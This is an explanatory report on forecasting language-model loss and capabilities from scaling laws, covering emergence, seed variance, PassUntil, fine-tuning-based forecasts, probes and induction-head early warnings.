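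### Why a checkpoint looks worse in the middle of a run

Forecasting from an early checkpoint of the large model itself avoids extrapolating from other models, but the checkpoint's loss is temporarily too high because of the learning rate. Developers usually raise the learning rate at the start of training, keep it high for much of the run, and lower it towards the end. A high rate speeds up progress but prevents the model from settling at the lower loss it would reach if the rate were reduced.

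Each training step estimates the gradient from a small batch of text, so the estimate is partly random. Suppose a model has one parameter, which is already close to the value with the lowest loss. With a small, constant learning rate *η* and random errors of variance *σ*² in the gradient, the parameter keeps moving around the best value. On average this adds about *ησ*²/4 to the loss, so halving the learning rate halves the extra loss. Real models are far more complicated, but their loss also falls late in training as the learning rate drops.

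A checkpoint halfway through a long run has a higher loss than a model that has finished a run of half the length. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the lowest loss for any given amount of compute always came from a run in its last 15%. A forecaster who compares an unfinished large model with finished small ones will underestimate the large one.

The cleanest correction is to compare only finished runs. Hoffmann's team trained each model size for four different lengths and matched the learning-rate schedule to each length. Within one large run, a developer can copy a checkpoint and train the copy briefly while lowering its learning rate. The copy shows what the model could do if training ended soon, though training it takes extra compute.

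A formula can make the correction without another run. Tissue and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, add a term for the learning rate:

loss at a given step = *L*₀ + *A*/*S*₁^*α* − *C* × *S*₂

*S*₁ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, and *S*₂ measures how much the learning rate has fallen. The term *A*/*S*₁^*α* captures ordinary progress, and *C* × *S*₂ is the additional drop in loss as the learning rate falls. After fitting the constants to one or two complete training curves, Tissue and Wang could predict the loss at any step under other schedules. But a forecaster can't estimate *C* from the early part of a new run, because the learning rate hasn't started to fall, and must get it from an earlier run.

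### One curve for every size

The loss curves of small models can be used to forecast the rest of a large model's curve if both have the same shape. Qiu and colleagues (2025) found such a shared shape in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*. When they plotted each model's loss against the fraction of its training completed, and rescaled the losses so that every run ended at 1, the curves from models of different sizes lined up on a single curve. When the learning rate fell towards the end of training, the curves differed less between model sizes than between runs with different random seeds.

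Their language models were small. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the result in *Scaling with Collapse* to models of up to 3.9 billion parameters, and identified three things that must match across sizes:

- the number of training tokens per parameter
- the shape of the learning-rate schedule
- the optimiser's timescale, which is roughly the fraction of the run over which it averages its updates

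The timescale is 1/(*ηλT*), where *T* is the number of training steps and *λ* is the weight decay, a setting that slightly shrinks the parameters at every step so that old updates fade. Meta's Llama 2 models differed in both timescale and tokens per parameter, and their curves did not collapse.

When the curves do collapse, forecasting the final loss is simple division. Suppose a small model's loss 30% of the way through training was 1.25 times its final loss. If a large model has a loss of 2.75 at the same point, its forecast is 2.75/1.25 = 2.20. Bergsma and colleagues reduced the noise by matching a whole stretch of the curve instead of a single point.

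In a test of different weight-decay settings on large models, forecasting final losses from partial runs identified a setting almost as good as the best one after 30% of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and after 10% for a 3.3-billion-parameter model. Choosing the run with the lowest current loss worked early on for the larger model but failed for the smaller one, because weight decay changes the timescale and the loss curves can cross. A formula for the shape of the curve, fitted to 111-million-parameter models, closely matched the curves of models that needed 1,000 times as much compute.

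Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) combined the shared shape with an ordinary scaling law in *Universal scaling law*. The scaling law forecasts the final loss and the shared shape fills in the rest of the curve, so the forecaster needs no results from the large run. Using models of 1.18 billion to 4.16 billion parameters, they predicted a 7-billion-parameter model's whole curve to within 0.5%. The average error was 0.16%, compared with 0.71% and 1.06% for two earlier ways of aligning the curves. The extrapolation was fairly short, however, because with the same number of tokens per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter model needed only about three times as much compute as the largest model in the fit.

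The pattern isn't limited to text. *Abra* (2026) reports that the training curves of six image-generating models collapsed within the first 15% of training.

A shared curve can also expose faults during a run. When Bergsma and colleagues trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model, its loss visibly rose only after 90% of training. Comparison with a 500-million-parameter model showed that the problem began at around 60%, just after the team restarted the job on different hardware allocations. They traced it to a numerical error that occurred only with certain batch sizes, fixed it, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. A forecast made at 30% would have missed the fault, so developers need to keep comparing the run with the reference curve afterward.

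Anyone comparing a run with its forecast should use the loss on held-out text. In Bergsma's largest models with the most data per parameter, the loss on training text fell below the shared curve late in the run, while the loss on held-out text stayed close to its forecast. The training loss alone would have made the models seem to be improving faster than they were.

Bergsma's team used educational, mathematical and programming text throughout training. Many developers, including the Olmo team, save some of their best data for midtraining, and a change of data can bend the loss curve where the reference curve has no bend. To forecast the loss after midtraining, a developer would need to make the same change when training the small models.

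## Can loss be turned into a forecast of what a model can do?

A developer that forecasts a final loss of 2.16 still doesn't know whether the model will pass a chemistry exam. Developers can forecast a task score from smaller models in two ways. In the two-stage method, they forecast the loss with a scaling law, then convert it into a score using a second curve fitted to models they have already tested. In the direct method, they fit a curve to the smaller models' scores and extend it to the planned amount of compute.

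### From loss to score

The best-known early success came from the two-stage route. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and used this conversion:

average error rate = *ε* − *k* × *e*^(−*γ* × loss)

Here *ε* is close to the error rate of random guessing, while *k* and *γ* control how quickly errors fall as the loss falls. A forecast that used a twentieth of the compute needed to train the largest model came within 0.05% of that model's true average error rate on 17 tasks. For models of the same size trained on two other datasets, the forecasts were off by 0.4% and 2.9%.

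Forecasts for single tasks were much less accurate. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, they missed the true error rate by 26% to 82%, depending on the training data. Averages are easier to forecast because misses in opposite directions cancel. If 17 independent forecasts each miss by about 5 points, their average will miss by about 5/√17, or 1.2 points. But a capability threshold usually concerns one ability, so an accurate forecast of the average is little help.

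Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks because at least one model with 154 million parameters had beaten chance on each by 10 points. This excluded abilities that small models lack, which are the hardest to forecast. Forecasting task performance also required larger models than forecasting loss did. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model in the fit, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

### From compute to score

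Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss altogether. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted this formula to each test:

−log(score) = *A* / compute^*α*

The score is a fraction between 0 and 1, adjusted so that random guessing counts as 0. Suppose one model scores 20% and another with ten times the compute scores 35%. The left-hand side of the formula falls from 1.61 to 1.05, which is 65% of its earlier value. Another tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 65% again, giving 0.68 and a score of 50%, and a further tenfold increase gives a score of 64%. The formula also gives scores of 8% and 2% for models with a tenth and a hundredth of the first model's compute. It can therefore describe scores that rise slowly, then faster, then slowly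 again.

On models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any used in the fit, the direct formula's predictions were off by an average of 2.0% of the true score. Two versions of the two-stage route were off by 6.4% and 6.7%, even though they often fitted the smaller models more closely. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors to mistakes compounding across the two stages. If a score rises by 10 points for every 0.1 drop in loss, an error of 0.02 in the loss forecast shifts the score forecast by two points, before the conversion from loss to score adds its own error.

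The direct route also did worse on hard tests. Its average error across the study's 12 tests was 4.7%, but it missed by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 13.4% of the true score on LBPP, a programming test. OpenAI had taken a similar route with GPT-4, forecasting its average log pass rate on the programming test HumanEval from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI noted that results on individual problems could get worse with scale even when the average improved smoothly.

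The direct formula can extend a rising score curve, but it can't predict when a flat one will start to rise. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because those scores varied too much, and they found that forecasts became reliable only above a level of compute that differed from task to task. An extrapolation of 6.7 times is also short compared with the gap between a small experiment and a frontier model.

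### How many tasks follow a predictable curve?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the 46 tasks that Gadre's team had tested. They found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. They sorted the other 28 into five patterns:

| Pattern | What happens to the score as models improve |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
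| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction |
| Noisy | It improves, but with wide scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat, then rises steeply |

The pattern can depend on the experiment as well as the task. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in DataDecide's. The DataDecide project used different models and a different number of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, the test of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre's data but not in DataDecide's. Lourie and colleagues attribute the missing trend to the narrower range of losses among the DataDecide models, another case of range restriction.

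The text used to measure loss can change which models appear better at a given loss. Researchers compared models trained on two text collections, RedPajama and the web collection C4, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. At the same loss on web text, the RedPajama models appeared to do better, but at the same loss on computer code, the C4 models did. RedPajama contains code, so training on it probably lowers the loss on code by more than it improves conversational question answering.

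The 39% figure isn't a general success rate for forecasts. Gadre's largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, and a test too hard for every model in a study will appear to have no trend. Krajewski's team used popular tests, kept the training recipe fixed and dropped the lowest scores, so its better results are not surprising. A developer should still check that a task follows a regular curve in its own models before forecasting from it. A new test of a dangerous ability may have too few scores above chance for this check.

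### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The breakthrough pattern is the most worrying one for safety, because small models give no sign of what a larger one will do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and lists dozens of examples. Small versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could barely add or subtract three-digit numbers, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Four- and five-digit sums needed 175 billion parameters.

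Experts can misread a flat performance curve. In the Word in Context test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when shown a single example, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a larger model of the same general design, later beat chance after training with about eight times the compute.

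Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mainly from harsh scoring. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If each part of the answer has the same independent chance *p* of being right, the chance of getting all *n* parts right is *p*^*n*. For a task with 20 steps:

| Accuracy per step | Steps right on average | Chance of completing the task |
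|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

The average number of correct steps rises by less than a quarter, while the chance of success rises about seventyfold. Small tests exaggerate this jump because a model that succeeds 1% of the time will often score zero on them.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of marking whole answers right or wrong, the sudden improvement became gradual. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also examined claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only for ranking the correct option first.

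### What smoother scoring leaves unsolved

An all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters. Someone following a 20-step laboratory procedure may need every step to work, so a model that gets 16 right may be of little use, while one that gets all 20 right may be dangerous. The jump in usefulness is then real, even though the underlying skill improved gradually.

In principle, a developer can forecast a model's accuracy per step and then calculate its chance of completing the whole task. But the calculation magnifies small errors. For a 20-step task, if the forecast accuracy is 0.95 and the true value could be anywhere from 0.94 to 0.96, the chance of success could be anywhere from 29% to 44%. The steps may also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time on 19 steps and 10% of the time on the last. Its average accuracy is about 0.95, which suggests a success rate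 of about 33%, but the true rate is 8%. If further training raises accuracy on the last step to 99%, the success rate will jump to 82%. A developer therefore has to measure the hardest steps separately. The calculation also assumes that the model never corrects its mistakes, so it underestimates the success rate of a model that does.

A smooth measure may not reveal when the useful score will rise. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved in small models whose scores stayed near chance. The models were making progress that their scores didn't reflect, but the researchers couldn't use the loss to predict the size at which scores would rise sharply. They also pointed out that sudden improvements occurred on classification tasks, where a lack of partial credit can't explain them.

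Some jumps remain under smoother measures. Barez and colleagues cite studies that found sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and inside models during single training runs. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a theoretical counterexample, a retrieval task that a model can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers, however its answers are scored. But the task is artificial, and a limit on depth can't explain an ability that appears partway through a training run, because the number of layers stays the same.

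### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

A score can also be unpredictable without jumping. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how the steps used to compute a multiple-choice score remove the regularity seen in the loss. The evaluator starts with the probability the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write, then divides this by the total probability of all the listed options. The model gets one point if the correct option has the largest share and zero otherwise.

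Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the three wrong options 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. The correct answer has half of the total, so the model is marked correct. A larger model gives the correct answer 0.04 and the first wrong option 0.05, with the other two unchanged. The correct answer's share falls to 40%, below the first wrong option's 50%, so the model is marked wrong. The larger model is better at predicting the correct answer, but its probability for one plausible wrong option has risen even more.

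The researchers measured how closely results on each question tracked training compute in five model families. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the options, that share fell to about 40%. Marking answers as right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

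In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues made some sudden improvements disappear by switching to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. The 2024 study found that the Brier score doesn't restore the lost predictability, because it also depends on the wrong options. Smooth scoring is therefore not enough for a good forecast. The developer must also forecast how much probability the model will give each wrong answer, or use a measure that ignores the wrong answers and so no longer forecasts the test score.

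### Abilities that begin below a certain loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, of 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time scored about as well as a larger one with the same loss.

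On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Two of the four were collections of school and professional exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. The others were GSM8K and a Chinese translation of it. None of the 28 smaller models trained for this comparison, on up to 500 billion tokens each, scored clearly above chance on these four tests, so a developer with only those models would have had no upward trend to extrapolate.

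Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous scores for the two exam collections, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but until then it was no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25% (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²). The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning to pick the right ones. Some of the gradual improvement that researchers find with continuous scores may be of this kind.

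If a developer knows the loss at which an ability appears, they can estimate how much compute it will take to get there. In the earlier example, two models had losses of 2.8 and 2.4, and the second was trained with a hundred times the compute. Suppose an ability appears at a loss of 2.2. Reaching it will take about 23 times the second model's compute if the loss floor is 1.5, about 39 times if it is 1.8, and 100 times if it is 2.0. That range is wide but still useful for planning. However, nobody knows where the threshold is until someone has trained a model past it. For an ability that no model has yet shown, a developer can forecast the loss but can't tell whether it will be low enough.

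The threshold of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other developers' models, because losses depend on the tokenizer and the text. It is also unclear what changes in a model at the threshold. Du and colleagues think the four tests are simply harder, and note that a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format showed no threshold. Other researchers attribute jumps on MMLU to models learning to answer in the required format. If so, a model that hasn't reached the threshold may already know many of the answers, and a little fine-tuning might reveal them.

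### When identical runs end differently

Most studies of emergence train one model of each size, so they can't show whether an ability becomes possible at a given size or one run happened to acquire it there. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times with different random seeds. In one experiment, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. With 200 runs at each size, the results often formed two clusters, one of runs that had learned a general method and one of runs that had not.

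The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. The most common result jumped once successes outnumbered failures, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have seen a sudden breakthrough. No single-layer model could do the task, so there was a real minimum size, but some runs succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most did.

The researchers found the same split in the 500-million-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5. Retraining it from scratch many times would have cost too much, so in each of 80 runs they reset the weights of its last attention layer and output layer to random values and continued training. When 10% of the training text came from MMLU, some runs scored near zero because they never learned to give a valid answer, while others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All 80 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter version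 learned to give valid answers. In a third experiment, on English grammar, most six-layer models learned the correct rule for forming questions, but some learned a simpler, wrong one and scored 0%.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured performance on the task with a continuous loss instead of accuracy. The ordinary training loss, however, had a smooth distribution with a single peak across the 80 runs. A developer can therefore forecast the training loss accurately and still not know which cluster the model will fall into.

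A rare skill hardly affects the average loss. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and acquiring it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.5. The average loss falls by only 0.00045. Even the Delphi forecast, which was accurate to within 0.2%, could be off by up to 0.004 at a loss of 2, about nine times the drop from acquiring the skill.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar randomness within ordinary pretraining. They used ten runs at each of the five PolyPythias sizes and checked when each run became able to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Every run at the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, but the timing varied from run to run. The probability of the correct token stayed very low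 and then jumped between consecutive checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart.

The leap coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Parts of the model that had spread their attention almost evenly began to focus on the few tokens that mattered. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns from 16 parts of the model into the checkpoint before the leap, that checkpoint gained most of the ability. This suggests it already had the rest of what the skill required. The main tests used single prompts and simple skills, so they don't show that complex abilities develop the same way.

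Given these results, a forecast should give the probability that a model acquires the ability and its likely score if it does, rather than an average score. If 30% of runs score 90 and the rest score zero, the average is 27, which no run will get. Estimating the probability takes many runs. If small models have a 20% chance of acquiring an ability, three runs will all miss it about half the time, and even ten will all miss it 11% of the time. The absence of a dangerous ability in a few small models is therefore poor evidence that the large one won't have it, especially since larger models acquired abilities more reliably in both studies.

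### When does equal loss mean equal ability?

The two-stage route assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to test when this holds. They changed one feature of training at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the same curve relating loss on general text to loss on test answers.

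Model size, the optimiser's settings and the amount of text a model can read at once had little or no effect on the curve. The tokenizer had only a small effect once the researchers measured loss per byte of text instead of per token. Replacing the standard transformer design with Mamba, which processes text very differently, also barely moved the curve. Changing the pretraining data moved it a lot, and even removing duplicate documents shifted it slightly.

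Two models with the same loss should have similar abilities if they learned from the same data, but may not if their data differed. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, general-knowledge scores still improved predictably with compute, but scores on mathematics and code stayed at chance.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers, not the number of questions a model got right. One of their Mamba models never beat chance on ARC Challenge, yet its loss on the answers followed the curve just as well. Models with equal loss can still score differently, because scores also depend on how much probability each model gives the wrong answers. Their main results also average several tests, which can hide the kind of split that Zhao's team found. The rule is most reliable for broad abilities that models of that size consistently acquire, and least reliable for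 a narrow ability that only some runs have begun to show.

The condition is easy to meet for a same-run forecast while the data mixture stays the same. A developer can fit the curve from loss to score on small models trained on that mixture, then use it to convert the large model's forecast loss into a forecast score. Midtraining changes the data mixture and breaks the condition, so both the loss forecast and the conversion curve then have to come from small models that have been through the same change.

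## Can a closer look at a checkpoint give earlier warning?

Curves like these are of little use while every checkpoint scores zero or no better than chance, but the model may already have part of the ability. Researchers have looked for signs of this by scoring answers more finely, by training a checkpoint briefly on the task, by examining its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), and by checking for the first parts of the mechanism behind the ability.

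### Counting rare successes

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces PassUntil, a method for measuring success rates that an ordinary test would record as zero. The model answers a question repeatedly until one or two answers pass, or until it reaches a limit of about 100,000 attempts. Its success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts.

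They trained one series of models on code and another on code and ordinary text. They used models of 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the success rates of models with 2.4 billion. For each question, they fitted a separate curve of the kind Krajewski's team used, with model size in place of compute.

| Test | Forecast | Actual success rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
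| HumanEval, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05% error that Hu and colleagues highlight is the smallest of the four. The extrapolation was also short. Data grew in proportion to model size, so training the largest model took only about 2.6 times as much compute as training the next largest.

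Some abilities grew faster than the curve predicts. Growth accelerated on five of eight tasks that required a model to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On the other three, the smallest models failed even after 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain two mechanisms for the same task, one of which starts out better but improves more slowly. The invented figures below show how this could mislead a forecaster.

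| Model size | Success rate from first mechanism | Success rate from second mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | Practically zero |
| 10 | 0.07% | 0.00003% |
| 100 | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

A developer who had tested only the first two sizes would forecast 0.3% for the largest model instead of 26%. Hu and colleagues checked only that this explanation fitted their curves, but it shows why even very precise measurements of small models can't rule out a later surge.

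PassUntil also needs automatic marking, since no expert could grade 100,000 answers to every question. It doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements.

### Following an expert's solution

Developers can avoid this sampling by giving the model a correct solution and measuring how well it predicts each token. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called rBridge. It measures the small model's loss on reasoning written by a frontier model, and gives more weight to tokens where the frontier model was confident. Formatting and arbitrary wording therefore count for less.

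They compared a 1-billion-parameter model with models of 13 billion and 32 billion parameters at 15 training checkpoints, using six tests of mathematics, science, common sense and programming. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the small model's accuracy tended to fall while the larger models improved. The table gives the average error, in points, when they predicted a large model's score from different measurements of the small model.

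| Measurement of the small model | Error for 13 billion | Error for 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers correct | 3.7 | 19.8 |
| Loss on the tests' own answers | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Loss on the frontier model's reasoning | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The same, weighted by confidence (rBridge) | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Most of the improvement came from written-out reasoning, and the weighting added little. The task was easier than real forecasting because Koh and colleagues fitted each curve to the large model's scores at most of the 15 points and predicted the rest. A developer would need scores from an earlier large model to do the same. When they applied the same curves to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on different data, the error was below 1.5 points on four of five tests. On the fifth, CommonsenseQA, they predicted 54.3% and the model scored 44.6%.

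Patel and colleagues removed the need for the expert's token probabilities, so the solutions can come from people or closed models. They calculate 80 statistics from the model's predictions on each solution, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's top five predictions, and select the one that extrapolates best in early training. In their Olmo 3 forecast, the average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 using loss. The method had the lowest error on only five of the ten tests, and its largest error was 6.9 points.

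Those ten tests were multiple-choice and fairly easy. On harder reasoning tests, Patel and colleagues forecast the statistic but not the score. They extrapolated the statistic to about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of its range. A developer could therefore predict how closely a future model will follow expert solutions without knowing how many problems it will solve.

A model may give high probability to each step of a laboratory plan when given the earlier steps, yet be unable to produce the plan on its own, because following a solution is easier than finding one. A rising score on expert solutions is therefore a good reason to test further, but it doesn't show that the model can write such solutions on its own.

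The measure also has to suit the models being compared. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 finished models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on six hard tests. A combination of their statistics had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true scores. The average for rBridge, which had worked well for models trained on the same data, was 0.33.

### Training a checkpoint on the task

Brief training on a task can bring out an ability that prompting doesn't. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to forecast when models would begin to succeed with only a few examples in the prompt. They took checkpoints of a small model that still scored at or near chance and fine-tuned copies of each on different amounts of task data. For each amount, they estimated the pretraining loss at which scores began to rise. More fine-tuning data made scores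 rise at a higher loss, and so in weaker models. They described the pattern with this formula:

loss at which the ability appears = *k* × (log *D*)^*α* + *C*

Here *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples. Extending the curve down to the few examples in a prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, and checked the forecasts on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tests, the forecast loss was within 0.1 of the true value. They then left out the later checkpoints to find how early the method worked. They measured the lead by dividing the compute of the first model to show the ability by that of the best model used in the forecast.

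| Test | Lead in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

Forecasts from still earlier checkpoints failed, some by a wide margin, and one GSM8K forecast failed between two that succeeded. The standard for success was also lenient, since a difference of 0.1 in loss is roughly the gap between a 3-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter one, each trained on a trillion tokens, according to the refitted version of Hoffmann's formula. But many of the actual errors were much smaller.

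The method's most ambitious forecast has not been tested. Even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. After fine-tuning all three sizes of Llama 2, Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability to solve these problems would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion. Testing this would require a larger model trained on the same data.

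Koh and colleagues found that fine-tuned scores from a 1-billion-parameter model were poor predictors of a 13-billion-parameter model's scores, with an average error of 5.1 points. This suggests that one round of fine-tuning isn't enough for a good prediction, but it doesn't refute Snell's method, because Koh and colleagues used the scores directly, without varying the amount of fine-tuning data.

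Fine-tuning is attractive for safety testing because a thief could also fine-tune a stolen checkpoint. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that it may reveal less about skills that combine many abilities, such as operating software over a long task. It also produces a model trained to do the dangerous task, and the developer then has to protect that model.

### Reading activations

Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a checkpoint's activations whether it would answer a question correctly. They had the checkpoint answer thousands of questions, usually eight times each, and measured its success rate on every question. The probe learned to predict those rates from the activations produced by the question alone. On later checkpoints, it made its predictions before the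 model began to answer.

Given one question that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 usually got right and one it usually got wrong, the best probe ranked the first higher about 79% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and predictions from loss reached 58%. A probe trained on the 200,000-step checkpoint still reached 75% on the final checkpoint. Results were similar for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo and for Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model from another developer.

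Testing a checkpoint with the probe took about three minutes instead of 47. Preparing the probe took more than eight hours, so a developer would need to run about a dozen evaluations to save time overall. For models that write out long reasoning, each evaluation was 232 times faster.

The probe gives results faster, but it can't forecast a later checkpoint's score because it needs activations from the checkpoint whose score it predicts. It can also underestimate a change in score. When Liu and colleagues damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its parameters, its average score fell by 20.5 points, but the probe predicted a fall of only 6 points. They did not test whether it would underestimate a sudden gain, which matters more for safety. If the early model fails every question, the probe has no examples of success to train on.

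### How induction heads form

The remaining approach requires knowing how the ability works. Researchers understand one case particularly well. If a story mentions "Mrs Okafor" and the word "Mrs" appears again a page later, a language model can predict "Okafor" by looking back at what followed the first "Mrs". *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes induction heads, which do this. They are among a model's many attention heads, small units that draw information from earlier tokens.

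*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) explains how an induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The previous-token head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Okafor" carries a record of "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head finds the matching record and copies "Okafor" into the prediction.

Induction heads form abruptly. According to Barez and colleagues, they appeared between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens in the models studied for *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), while the overall loss showed only a small bump. When researchers in the 2022 study changed the models' design so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models gained an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never developed, which is evidence that induction heads cause the ability.

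*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that a simple equation using batch size and the length of text the model processes at once predicts when induction heads form, and that model size makes no difference. But the equation gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, so it can't explain why one of those runs forms induction heads before another.

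### Forecasting one run at a time

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict those differences by watching for the previous-token head. He trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language with identical settings and different random seeds. The models began to copy repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The earlier the previous-token head formed, the earlier copying began, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The warning typically came 975 steps before copying began, about 15% of the training needed to reach that point. An alarm based on loss predicted the order of the runs equally well but came only 50 steps ahead.

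A useful alarm must also not go off when a model won't acquire the ability. Howe trained 15 more models that couldn't acquire it, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None set off the alarm.

He then pre-registered his rule by publishing it before training the models that would test it. The rule predicted that copying would begin 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. This was correct in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a new language. Six further runs, in which the model couldn't acquire the ability, produced no false alarms.

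Howe next designed a language in which knowing the previous token was useful for a reason other than copying. The alarm went off in all 10 runs that could never learn to copy. He then required an early trace of copying at the same checkpoint as the previous-token head. This combined alarm did not go off in any of those 10 runs, and in runs that did learn to copy, it typically went off 1,900 steps before the ability appeared. Across the whole project, it gave no false alarms in the 33 runs that couldn't learn to copy, though that result is still consistent with an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

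The forecast of a fixed gap also failed, because halving either the learning rate or the batch size made the gap about 2.3 times as long. Howe instead forecast that copying would begin at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. This forecast succeeded in all five runs of another pre-registered test, but it is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,000, the original rule gives a window of 300 steps and the new one a window of 1,250. The original 30 runs differed by only 1,750 steps in total.

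Howe reports other failures from experiments on grokking, in which a model memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. On one set of tasks, no method could keep false alarms below 5%, because some runs that never succeeded showed stronger signs of progress than runs that did. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but failed its pre-registered test. It had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training, not the coming ability.

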